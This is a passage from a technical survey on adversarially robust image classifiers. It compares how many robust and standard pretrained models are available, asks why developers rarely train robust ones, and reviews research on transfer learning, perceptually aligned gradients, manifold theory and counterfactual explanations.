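PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists 115 sets of ImageNet classification weights in Torchvision, the library that supplied many of Bunzel's baselines, and labels none of them as adversarially trained. PyTorch Image Models (2026), usually called timm, is much larger. *Pandora's Regret* (2026), a paper on how to rank classifiers, counted 601 pretrained models in timm that accept 224 by 224 pixel images and have at most 50 million parameters.

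Croce and colleagues list 29 robust ImageNet models for ℓ∞ attacks on RobustBench, not counting the standard ResNet-50. Three reuse other networks (two MeanSparse models and MixedNUTS), and the other 26 come from only 11 papers. AdvXL adds two more. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used a robust ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 that are not on RobustBench, which brings the total to at least 33. Research groups have also released ℓ2-trained networks and robust CLIP encoders, but there are still far fewer robust models than standard ones.

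| Collection | Models | Weights per network | Clean accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchvision | 115 | 1.2 million to 645 million | 56.5% to 88.6% |
| timm, smaller models only | 601 | Up to 50 million | Varies |
| RobustBench, ImageNet ℓ∞ | 29 | 12 million to about 200 million | 52.9% to 81.5% |
| AdvXL | 2 | About 630 million and 1 billion | 83.9% |

Most robust classifiers are poor starting points for work on ordinary photographs. Of the 186 models that Bunzel took from RobustBench, 156 classify only the tiny CIFAR pictures. The smallest robust ImageNet network on RobustBench is a ResNet-18, while Torchvision has 33 sets of weights for smaller networks, many of them designed for phones.

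Standard models also train on more varied data. The 20 most accurate ImageNet models in timm all trained on larger datasets before fine-tuning on ImageNet, and some timm models cover 11,821 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000. Among the robust classifiers counted here, only the AdvXL networks trained adversarially on web-scale data.

The gap between the number of standard and adversarially trained classifiers available seems to be growing. Between September 2025 and November 2026, timm's maintainers added the image encoders of several large AI models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek-V4. Their release notes for that period don't mention any adversarially trained network.

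Timm contains one family of models trained on adversarial images, the AdvProp versions of EfficientNet. Their developers evidently had the tools for adversarial training but used them to raise clean accuracy. AdvProp treats adversarial images as extra training data, keeps separate normalisation statistics for them, and discards those statistics after training, so the resulting classifier is not robust in the sense used here.

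### Competition on clean accuracy

For each set of weights, PyTorch's table lists two measures of clean accuracy, the size of the network and the compute per prediction. The timm library groups some of its models into collections, such as the fastest models above 80% or 86% accuracy. Its *Results* page also links to accuracies on out-of-distribution images, which differ from the training data, but these measure performance under natural changes, not attacks.

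Updates to torchvision also prioritize clean accuracy. PyTorch has released a second set of weights for 24 architectures, all with higher clean accuracy than the first. The default ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.9%. The best robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench, at 64.0%, would rank above only four entries in the table: AlexNet, two SqueezeNets and the smallest ShuffleNet.

A larger robust network can reach respectable accuracy, but its size means that every prediction takes more computation. Torchvision's EfficientNetV2-S, at 84.2%, is slightly more accurate than AdvXL's ViT-g and has only 21.5 million weights, compared with ViT-g's billion.

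Bunzel argues from a buyer's perspective that lower accuracy means more mistakes, unhappier users and possibly lost revenue. A buyer might accept losing 2 points of accuracy for protection against attacks, but losing 10 might make the model unusable. This is a researcher's argument rather than a report of what companies have decided, but it fits what the model libraries display.

Still, a developer could release a robust model alongside the standard one. Torchvision already hosts up to four sets of weights for one architecture, so it could add a robust set without lowering accuracy for people who use the existing ones.

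### Who pays and who benefits?

Adversarial training needs extra compute, which the developer pays for, but it benefits users who face attacks or need a robust input gradient. Most pretrained weights are free to download, so the developer can't recover the cost from those users.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* describes the compute demands of adversarial training as an obstacle to scaling it up. The funding of AdvXL illustrates the problem. The paper acknowledges a gift from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and computing support from Google and the Center for AI Safety, and AdvXL's developers gave away the two networks.

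However, compute is a weak reason for a company that already has a large standard model not to make a robust version, since fine-tuning made CLIP robust with a tiny fraction of its original training compute. A lab could add a robust version to most releases with a similar fraction of the compute if it expected enough people to use it. Low demand therefore seems a better explanation than high cost for the largest developers, although cost still matters to university groups, which produce much of the research on robust models.

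Adversarial training can also fail, which adds risk and expense. But using multi-step attacks and starting from a standard pretrained model avoids the best-known failures, so this risk is unlikely to be the reason well-funded labs don't use adversarial training today.

### One budget for every user

Adversarial training requires developers to make assumptions about attackers that standard training does not. They must choose a perturbation norm and budget before training, for users whose images and needs vary widely.

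In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ImageNet networks with different ℓ2 budgets, reused them for 12 other classification tasks, and found that the best budget varied widely between tasks. Clean accuracy was highest with a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 1 on CIFAR-100. For most of the other tasks, the best budgets were about ten times smaller.

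Their explanation is that some tasks depend on finer detail. Suppose two classes differ only in one pixel, which is 0 in one class and 0.1 in the other. A standard network can separate them perfectly. A network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 has learned to ignore changes up to that size, so it may treat the two classes as the same. Telling aircraft models apart is a less extreme version of this problem.

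Salman and colleagues tested the idea by shrinking the pictures in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy then varied with the budget in much the same way on every dataset. This supports their explanation, although resolution is only a rough measure of how much detail a task needs.

A developer could release several versions trained with different perturbation budgets, as Salman and colleagues did, but each requires another training run. The choice of norm may matter less for very large networks, because AdvXL's ViT-g resisted ℓ2 attacks well.

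### How realistic are small perturbations?

An attacker who uses small perturbations must control the exact pixel values that reach the classifier. They also need a reason to keep the picture looking almost unchanged, and access to either the network's weights or a similar network they can use to prepare the attack.

Some real situations meet all three conditions. A person uploading a copyrighted picture may want to evade an automatic filter without spoiling the picture, and an advertiser may want to get an ad past a visual ad blocker without spoiling the ad. Public pretrained weights make the last condition easier to meet. If a company builds its filter on a downloadable network, an attacker can download the same network and compute perturbations on it, many of which also work on related networks such as the filter.

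In many other situations, the attacker has no reason to keep changes hard to see. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, cover part of it, add text or try a different picture. An attacker who places an object in front of a camera can't set individual pixel values, and a person may never look at the resulting image. Resistance to changes of 4/255 doesn't guarantee resistance to any of these attacks.

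A developer who expects mostly visible tampering, or ordinary blur and noise, therefore has good reason to prioritize other work over adversarial training. How many developers think this way is unknown, and the argument is based on how the attacks work, not on counts of real incidents. Standard networks are still not safe from an attacker who meets the conditions.

RobustBench, the main benchmark, gives six reasons for studying robustness to small perturbations: security, transfer to new tasks, interpretability, generalisation, resistance to unfamiliar perturbations and more stable training of image generators. If robust networks are useful for the purposes other than security, developers may have reason to train them even where nobody attacks.

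### Do robust networks transfer better?

Most people download a pretrained classifier to transfer it to another task. Salman and colleagues compared standard and robust versions of four residual networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and two widened versions of ResNet-50. They transferred each network in two ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the last layer of features. In full-network transfer, they started from the pretrained weights and updated all of them.

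The table gives clean accuracy on each task, averaged over ten runs, for the best architecture, settings and (for robust networks) budget.

| Task | Fixed features, robust | Fixed features, standard | Full network, robust | Full network, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 44.24% | 38.52% | 86.26% | 86.19% |
| Birds | 50.75% | 48.40% | 76.41% | 75.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 81.29% | 98.70% | 97.72% |
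| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% | 89.22% | 86.20% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 92.54% | 90.01% | 95.67% | 94.85% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 85.16% | 82.87% | 87.92% | 86.54% |
| Cars | 51.35% | 44.54% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Textures | 70.38% | 70.32% | 77.05% | 76.11% |
| Flowers | 92.05% | 91.83% | 96.94% | 97.13% |
| Food | 69.32% | 65.73% | 89.10% | 88.61% |
| Pets | 92.08% | 91.92% | 94.36% | 94.43% |
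| Scenes | 58.80% | 56.02% | 64.97% | 63.90% |

With fixed features, the robust networks lead on every task, by 5.2 points on average. The two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the combined lead, and without them the average is 2.7 points. CIFAR pictures contain little fine detail once enlarged to ImageNet size, which suits the robust networks because they rely less on such detail. With full-network transfer, the average lead shrinks to 0.75 points. The robust networks are ahead on nine tasks, level on cars and slightly behind on flowers and pets.

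It is surprising that robust networks can transfer better than standard ones, because they have lower ImageNet accuracy, and earlier work had found that more accurate ImageNet networks transfer better. Salman and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately. They trained several architectures with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and found that higher ImageNet accuracy went with higher CIFAR-10 accuracy among these equally robust networks. The least accurate robust network had 41.0% accuracy on ImageNet but reached 96.0% on CIFAR-10 after transfer, while the standard network of the same architecture had 61.0% on ImageNet and reached 95.6% on CIFAR-10.

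The transfer accuracy of standard networks levelled off or fell as they became wider, while that of robust networks kept rising.

Salman and colleagues also used standard and robust ResNet-50 networks as starting points for object detectors on PASCAL VOC and COCO, and for a system that outlines objects in COCO images. The best robust starting point beat the standard one in all three cases. For PASCAL VOC, they compared one standard network with 12 robust ones, so the best of the 12 may have done better partly by luck. For the classification tasks, they guarded against this by choosing the budget with one set of random seeds and measuring accuracy with another.

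These experiments measured accuracy on clean images, so they don't show that the adapted networks remained robust. They also compared networks with the same few architectures, whereas a user today can choose a standard network that is far more accurate or was trained on far more data.

Evidence from newer networks is less favourable, though it comes from different experiments. When Ngnawé and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a ConvNeXt, starting from standard weights and gradually raising the perturbation budget matched or beat starting from robust weights on clean accuracy. Robust CLIP encoders also lose zero-shot accuracy, although fitting a new last layer might recover some of it. The 2020 results are good evidence that robust residual networks can be better starting points, but not that robust versions of the best current models would be.

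### Paying once

Robust pretraining could be worthwhile even without better clean accuracy if later users inherited the robustness, as *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) argues. At present, each new task generally needs its own adversarial training. A large organisation could instead train one robust model, let others adapt it cheaply and recover the cost by licensing it.

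Adversarial pretraining would take less total compute than adversarial fine-tuning for each task if the model were used for more than roughly 770 tasks. This estimate compares 300 epochs of training on ImageNet, which process about 384 million pictures, with 50 epochs of fine-tuning on 10,000 pictures, which process 500,000. It assumes that attacks multiply the compute per picture by the same factor in both cases. Popular pretrained models probably have far more than 770 uses. But the estimate also assumes that ordinary fine-tuning preserves the robustness, which is difficult to achieve.

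Kumano proves that robustness can carry over to a new task in a simplified setting. The model is a linear transformer, which omits the usual nonlinear steps. It receives N labelled examples of a new task and one new input, and predicts the input's class without changing its weights (in-context learning). The examples are clean, but an attacker may alter the new input.

Each task has two classes, whose examples follow normal distributions around a mean vector and its negative. All tasks share the same mean μ and covariance Σ, but each one rotates them in a different random direction. Before rotation, the best robust classifier has the weights

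w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ

where I is the identity matrix and τ is the number for which τ times the length of w equals the ℓ2 budget. Without an attacker, τ is zero, and the classifier gives large weights to features with little noise, even if their signal is small. A positive τ acts like extra noise in every feature, which reduces those weights.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The table compares the best standard and robust weights for an ℓ2 budget of 0.248.

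| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard | 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 50.5% |
| Best robust | 0.84 and 1 | 89.1% | 80.1% |

Kumano shows that a single adversarially pretrained transformer can learn the right robust weights for each new task from its clean examples. Its error exceeds the lowest possible robust error by an amount proportional to 1/N. The network needs enough layers, at least two in this example because the features have two noise levels. A transformer with standard pretraining can't match this, even with unlimited tasks and examples. However, adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data, and the robust model needs more examples of each new task.

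The proof's setting differs greatly from how deployed image models are used. Its tasks are all rotations of one problem, so a new task has the same signal and noise as the old ones. A user who adapts an ImageNet network to medical scans changes much more than the rotation. The proof is also about in-context learning, whereas most users of image classifiers train a new last layer or update the whole network.

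The nearest practical example is LLaVA, which became resistant to targeted attacks by using a robust CLIP encoder. But LLaVA left the encoder unchanged and used it for much the same purpose as it was trained for. A user who updates all of an encoder's weights on clean images may lose some or all of the robustness that another developer paid to add.

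## Why do robust classifiers have more meaningful gradients?

Robust training probably makes input gradients more meaningful by removing a classifier's sensitivity to changes that never occur in natural pictures. The classifier then responds mostly to changes that do occur, such as the differences between a cat and a dog, which people can recognise. The reverse is also partly true, since networks trained to have more orderly gradients become more robust without training on any attacks. But even the most robust networks confidently classify many pictures that look like noise to people.

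### What the gradients look like

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss as an image, only rescaling and clipping the values. The gradient looked like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks it traced edges and other visible parts of the object.

The difference is clearer after many gradient steps. Suppose we use PGD on a picture of a dog to raise the score for "cat", with a much larger budget than in adversarial training. With a standard network, the picture becomes grainy and the network becomes confident that it shows a cat, but a person still sees a dog. With a robust network, the picture gradually acquires the features of a cat. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, ran this test on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 40, enough to change every pixel value by about 10%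 of its range. They called gradients "perceptually aligned" if they produce recognisable features of the target class.

Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that people ignore the small perturbations used in training, so a network that has learned to ignore them too should rely on features closer to the ones people use. This explains why robust networks stop using patterns that people can't see, but not why the remaining gradient forms coherent shapes.

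### Measuring alignment

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) compared gradients with the edges in 10,000 ImageNet pictures. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute gradient of the class score across the three colours and measured how sharply the picture changes there. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two was −0.45 for a standard Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one. The standard network was most sensitive in flat regions, and the robust one at edges.

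The gradients also differ in size. The absolute values of the loss gradient summed to 3,892 on average for a standard Swin-B and 37 for a robust one. As in the linear example at the start, a small ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by roughly the budget times this sum, so the gradient's size is almost a direct measure of robustness, though it doesn't explain the gradient's direction.

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) measured the alignment between the gradient and the picture. For a linear classifier with weights w and no constant term, the link between alignment and robustness is exact, because the distance from a picture x to the decision boundary, |w·x| / ‖w‖, is also the length of the part of x that lies along the gradient. The link weakens as networks become less linear. *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy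 and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) fed gradient maps to a separate classifier, trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and counted how often it recognised the right class.

None of these measures involves people. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) warned that claims about alignment with human perception rested mostly on visualisations and that testing them would require human subjects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reported such a test, in which small image changes found with robust networks strongly disrupted people's ability to name a picture's category, or led them to report a wrong category chosen in advance. This is better evidence of alignment than a correlation with edges, because objects of every class have edges.

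### The gradient of a perfect classifier

Probability theory tells us what the gradient of a perfect classifier would be. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of class y given picture x, p(x|y) the density of pictures within that class, and p(x) the density of all pictures. Bayes' rule is

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

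The share of pictures in the class, p(y), does not depend on x, so its derivative with respect to the pixels is zero. This leaves

∇ₓ log p(y|x) = ∇ₓ log p(x|y) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

The gradient of a log density is called a score (not to be confused with a classifier's class scores), and it points towards more typical pictures. For the class "cat", the first term on the right points towards more typical cat pictures, and the second towards more typical pictures of any kind. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only what distinguishes cat pictures from other pictures.

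For example, suppose a picture consists of two numbers, x₁ for the object and x₂ for the background. The object has mean +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and the background has mean 0 in both. Within each class, both numbers have variance 1, and the classes are equally common. At the point (0, 0.5), the score for the first class is (1, −0.5) and the score for all pictures is (0, −0.5). Their difference is (1, 0), because the background terms cancel.

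### Changes that natural pictures never show

A classifier can give the right probabilities for every natural picture and still have the wrong gradient. Suppose we add a third number, x₃, to the example, and it is 0 in every natural picture. The perfect classifier has log-odds of 2x₁, and a classifier with log-odds of 2x₁ + 100x₃ gives the same answers on natural pictures. But its gradient is (2, 0, 100), which points almost entirely in a meaningless direction. It is also easy to attack, because changing x₃ from 0 to −0.04 lowers the log-odds of a picture with x₁ = 1 from 2 to −2.

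Ordinary training does not penalize the extra term, because x₃ never varies in the training data. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a more general result from Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adversarial training does penalize the extra term, because the attacker can change x₃.

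Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, developed this idea into a theory. They assume that natural pictures lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. At any natural picture, some small changes lead along the surface to other natural pictures, and the rest lead off it. For very small random noise u, with u_off the part that leads off the manifold, they proved that

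E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

The left side is the share of the classifier's sensitivity that comes from changes off the manifold, and the right side is the share of the squared gradient that points off it. The proof uses the fact that, for small noise u, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately the gradient times u. If the noise is random and equally large in every direction, the average square of this product is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. In the example above, the off-manifold share is 10,000 / 10,004, or nearly 100%. If training reduced the weight on x₃ from 100 to 0.2, the share would fall to about 1%.

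This theorem expresses one property in two ways, so the theory depends on two further claims. One is that a perfect classifier's gradient lies along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues derive this from the Bayes identity, after adding slight noise to the data so that the densities also exist off the manifold. The scores for the individual classes all lie along the manifold, and so does their weighted average, which is the score for all pictures. The difference between a class's score and the score for all pictures therefore lies along the manifold too, and any background that is independent of the class cancels in the subtraction.

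The other claim is that robust training moves real networks towards this ideal, although it penalizes sensitivity in every direction equally. Their argument is easiest to see with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

loss + λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖²

A classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing that sensitivity eventually raises the loss. Sensitivity off the manifold does not improve accuracy on natural pictures, so training can remove it without raising the loss. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this claim for neural networks.

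### Too little and too much robustness

To test the theory, Srinivas and colleagues trained increasingly robust ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They made the networks robust with several methods, including adversarial training, training on noisy pictures and penalizing large gradients. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture to 128 numbers and rebuilds it. Then they measured how much each classifier's output changed after random perturbations along the manifold and off it.

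They also compared each classifier's gradient with the score from a diffusion model, using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that matches human judgements well. A diffusion model's output gives the score directly, because removing noise from a picture requires estimating which nearby pictures are more typical. The pattern was the same for all the training methods.

| Amount of robustness | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to score |
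|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Intermediate | Low | Moderate | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Very low | Low | Falls steeply | Declining |

With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. Increasing robust training at first reduced only the off-manifold sensitivity. Beyond a certain point, it also reduced sensitivity to changes along the manifold, including those that turn one class into another, and accuracy fell. On ImageNet, the gradients' similarity to the score also rose with robustness in the networks that Salman and colleagues released. On a 64 by 64 pixel version of ImageNet, excessive robustness again lowered both accuracy and similarity.

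These results suggest that gradients are most meaningful at a certain level of robustness. Srinivas and colleagues propose that training should not make a model more robust than a perfect classifier would be. Nobody knows what that level is for real images, but the proposal fits Pang and colleagues' argument that the usual objective requires too much stability.

In a separate experiment, Srinivas and colleagues tested whether robust networks ignore irrelevant content. They placed the letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network. Ordinary pictures often don't separate relevant and irrelevant content so cleanly. If a dataset has many varied classes, the background may help identify the class,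 and then even a perfect classifier's gradient would include it.

The evidence for the theory is good but indirect. The 128-dimensional manifold is an estimate, and the comparison uses the score of a diffusion model, whereas the Bayes identity uses the difference between two scores. A gradient could therefore resemble the score partly because it contains background that a perfect classifier would ignore. The theory is already influencing practice. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, cites it as a reason for using robust networks to make counterfactual images.

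### Smoothed classifiers

If this theory is right, any robust classifier should have aligned gradients, regardless of how it was made robust. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing, averaging the network's outputs over noisy copies of the picture instead of counting votes. They used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet pictures but no adversarial ones. The exact average is impossible to compute, so at each step they averaged the gradients of the target class's score over 20 noisy copies, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Following this gradient produced visible features of the target class, as it does with an adversarially trained network.

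When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, features of the target class tended to appear scattered across the picture, but at 1.0 the procedure tended to produce a single coherent object. More noise also makes a smoothed classifier more robust but less accurate, so alignment rose with robustness within this method too, at least as judged by eye.

The manifold theory is a plausible explanation. Noisy images fill the space around natural ones, so training on them determines how the network behaves off the manifold, where ordinary training leaves it unconstrained.

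### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed pictures. Their loss is

L(f(x), y) + λ · Σ_t [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f_t(x), g(x, t) ) ]

where f_t is the network's score for class t, and g(x, t) is a target direction that should make x look more like that class. The cosine depends only on the gradient's direction, so the loss does not directly reward small gradients.

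Nobody has a perfect set of target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several. The simplest pointed from x to an arbitrary training picture of class t, to the average picture of the class, or to the nearest picture of the class. The most principled target used the Bayes identity, under which subtracting a diffusion model's score estimate without the class label from its estimate with the label gives the gradient that a perfect classifier should have. Diffusion models work on noisy pictures, and the noise level here must be moderate, because too much noise leaves the direction with little relation to the original picture and too little makes the two scores almost identical.

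The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Towards one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Towards the nearest picture | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion-based directions | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
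| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Every target made the network much more robust, and raising λ increased both robustness and visible alignment. However, all these networks lost more clean accuracy than the adversarially trained ones. The adversarial baseline is also fairly weak. Plain PGD training of a ResNet-18 reached 44.33% under the same ℓ∞ attack in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

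The method did better in settings where adversarial training works poorly. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, the diffusion-based version reached 74.79% clean accuracy and 43.53% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 54.90% and 28.30% for adversarial training. With a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it reached 85.75% clean accuracy and 61.02% robust accuracy under ℓ2 attack, compared with 72.81% and 42.99%. Adding the gradient term to TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10 raised clean accuracy from 83.04% to 84.59% and ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78%.

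### Does alignment cause robustness?

Ganz and colleagues' experiments show that changing a network's gradients at natural pictures can make it robust, but they are weaker evidence that the gradients have to be meaningful to people. The direction from a picture of a dog towards one arbitrary picture of a cat is a crude guide to making the dog look like a cat, yet training gradients to match it produced most of the ℓ2 robustness achieved with the diffusion-based target. Part of the benefit may come from making gradients vary smoothly and predictably from one picture to the next. Training gradients to match an arbitrary fixed pattern of noise would help to separate this effect from that of meaningfulness.

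In earlier work, *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019), a network gained robustness by learning to match the input gradients of a robust one. But that robust network had been adversarially trained, so the result can't show whether aligned gradients alone are enough to make a network robust.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran two experiments on ImageNet that avoid this problem. In one, they penalized the size of the loss gradient, and in the other, they trained the class gradients to match the edges in the image. They didn't train on adversarial images in either experiment. All the networks in the table are Swin-B transformers, and the attack budget is 4/255.

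| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Correlation of gradient with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.20% | 56.16% | +0.56 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 |
| Gradient matched to edges | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 |

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues treat the last row as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But the network in that row is the least robust of the three trained for robustness or alignment, even though its gradients match edges best. The edge target is also the same for every class, so it contains no information about what distinguishes a cat from a dog. It may help simply because, when the gradients of all the likely classes point the same way, a perturbation raises or lowers their scores together and changes their order less.

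The penalty on gradient size supports the manifold theory more directly. It contains no information about edges or human perception, yet it produced gradients that correlate with edges as strongly as those from adversarial training, and it reached over 90% of adversarial training's robust accuracy. We would expect this if small gradients are the main cause of robustness and training mostly keeps the sensitivity that helps with natural images. The penalty takes about 63% of the compute of three-step adversarial training.

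How well the gradient penalty works also depends on the network's activation function. A ResNet-50 with ReLU units, whose output has a sharp corner at zero, reached only 6.8% robust accuracy with the penalty. Replacing them with smooth GELU units raised this to 30.0%, close to the 32.6% from adversarial training. To reduce the gradient's size, training has to differentiate the gradient itself, and the gradient of a ReLU network changes in sudden jumps.

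Robustness and perceptual alignment both seem to come from low sensitivity to changes not found in natural images, so training for either one tends to produce some of the other.

### Perceptual manifolds

The experiments above mostly examine how networks behave near natural images, but Salvatore and colleagues looked at the whole space of possible inputs. They call the high-confidence set described in the first section, with its 90% threshold, the network's perceptual manifold for a class. To sample it, they start from random pixel values, follow the gradient of the class's log probability, clip values to the permitted range and stop when the probability passes 90%.

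They measured the dimension of this set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is only about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance. The nearest-neighbour method compares each sample's distances to its two closest neighbours. These distances become more alike as the dimension grows. The method underestimates high dimensions unless there are enormous numbers of samples.

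| CIFAR-10 pictures in one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures | About 10 | About 20 |
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Most robust networks | About 250 | At least 150 |

The maximum possible value is 3,072. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural pictures. CLIP's ratio was over 135,000, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

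To show why a high dimension makes a network vulnerable, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the space of D pixel values. In each direction that the ellipsoid doesn't cover, the average squared distance between it and a random picture is 1/6. The total squared distance is therefore at least about (D − d)/6, or roughly 510 for a 10-dimensional set in CIFAR-10's space. For a set that covers all 3,072 dimensions, it falls to about 50 rather than to zero, because the ellipsoid has a limited size. That is still an ℓ2 distance of about 7, four times the largest change that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows, so the model explains why higher-dimensional sets are closer to a random picture but not why tiny attacks succeed.

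### The test on 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to about 74%. As they predicted, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and these lay farther from random starting points. The average squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

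Even in the most robust networks, perceptual manifolds have far too many dimensions by human standards, and most samples from them look like noise. The recognisable samples come from the classes with the fewest dimensions. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples for deer, dog and horse were recognisable, with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. In the fast-trained network of Wong and colleagues, which had 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and no class produced recognisable samples.

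Since the sampling follows the input gradient, these results also show a limit of perceptual alignment. A robust network's gradient can add convincing features to a natural image but still produce only more noise when sampling starts from random noise. This makes sense if robust training mainly corrects the network's behaviour near the training images.

The dimension estimates need some caution, because a million images of random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the standard network's figure. Sampling barely moves the starting points in that network, so the samples keep the noise's high dimension. The set must still spread through nearly the whole space to be so close to every starting point, but dimension and distance are not independent tests of the theory.

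The 90% threshold also selects much more extreme inputs for robust networks than for standard ones. Robust networks usually give correctly classified test pictures a probability of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often exceed 95%. This difference may account for part of the robust networks' lower dimension. Nobody has yet trained a network specifically to reduce this dimension, so we can't tell from the correlation whether doing so would improve robustness.

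The number of input values may itself affect robustness. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as inputs grow, but left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks. Input size can't be the whole explanation, because all 18 of Salvatore and colleagues' networks take 3,072 values and their robustness varies greatly.

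## How does the gap limit explanations of a classifier's decisions?

Explanations built from a standard classifier's input gradient usually look like noise. Those built from a robust classifier are easier to understand, but they explain the robust classifier's decisions, not the standard one's. An organisation can avoid this mismatch by using the robust classifier for the decisions too, but those decisions will be less accurate. Most later methods keep the standard classifier and add a helper model to make its explanations understandable, which makes it hard to tell how much of an explanation comes from the classifier and how much from the helper.

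*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) explains the decisions of a robust ResNet-50 with 57.5% accuracy on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 has 76.0%. The two networks must therefore classify at least 18.5% of the test images differently. On those images, an explanation of the robust network's decision can't explain the standard network's. Even where their decisions match, the two networks may rely on different features.

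### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a minimally changed version of a picture that the classifier assigns to another chosen class. If a classifier labels a bird "kite", a counterfactual for "bald eagle" might give the bird a white head, which would suggest that the classifier uses head colour to tell the two apart. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, write the usual objective as

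min over x′ of λ₁ · L(f(x′), t) + λ₂ · d(x′, x)

where x is the original picture, t is the target class and d is a distance. The first term raises the probability of the target class, and the second keeps the new picture close to the original. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, replace the distance term with a fixed budget:

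max over x′ of p(t | x′), with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

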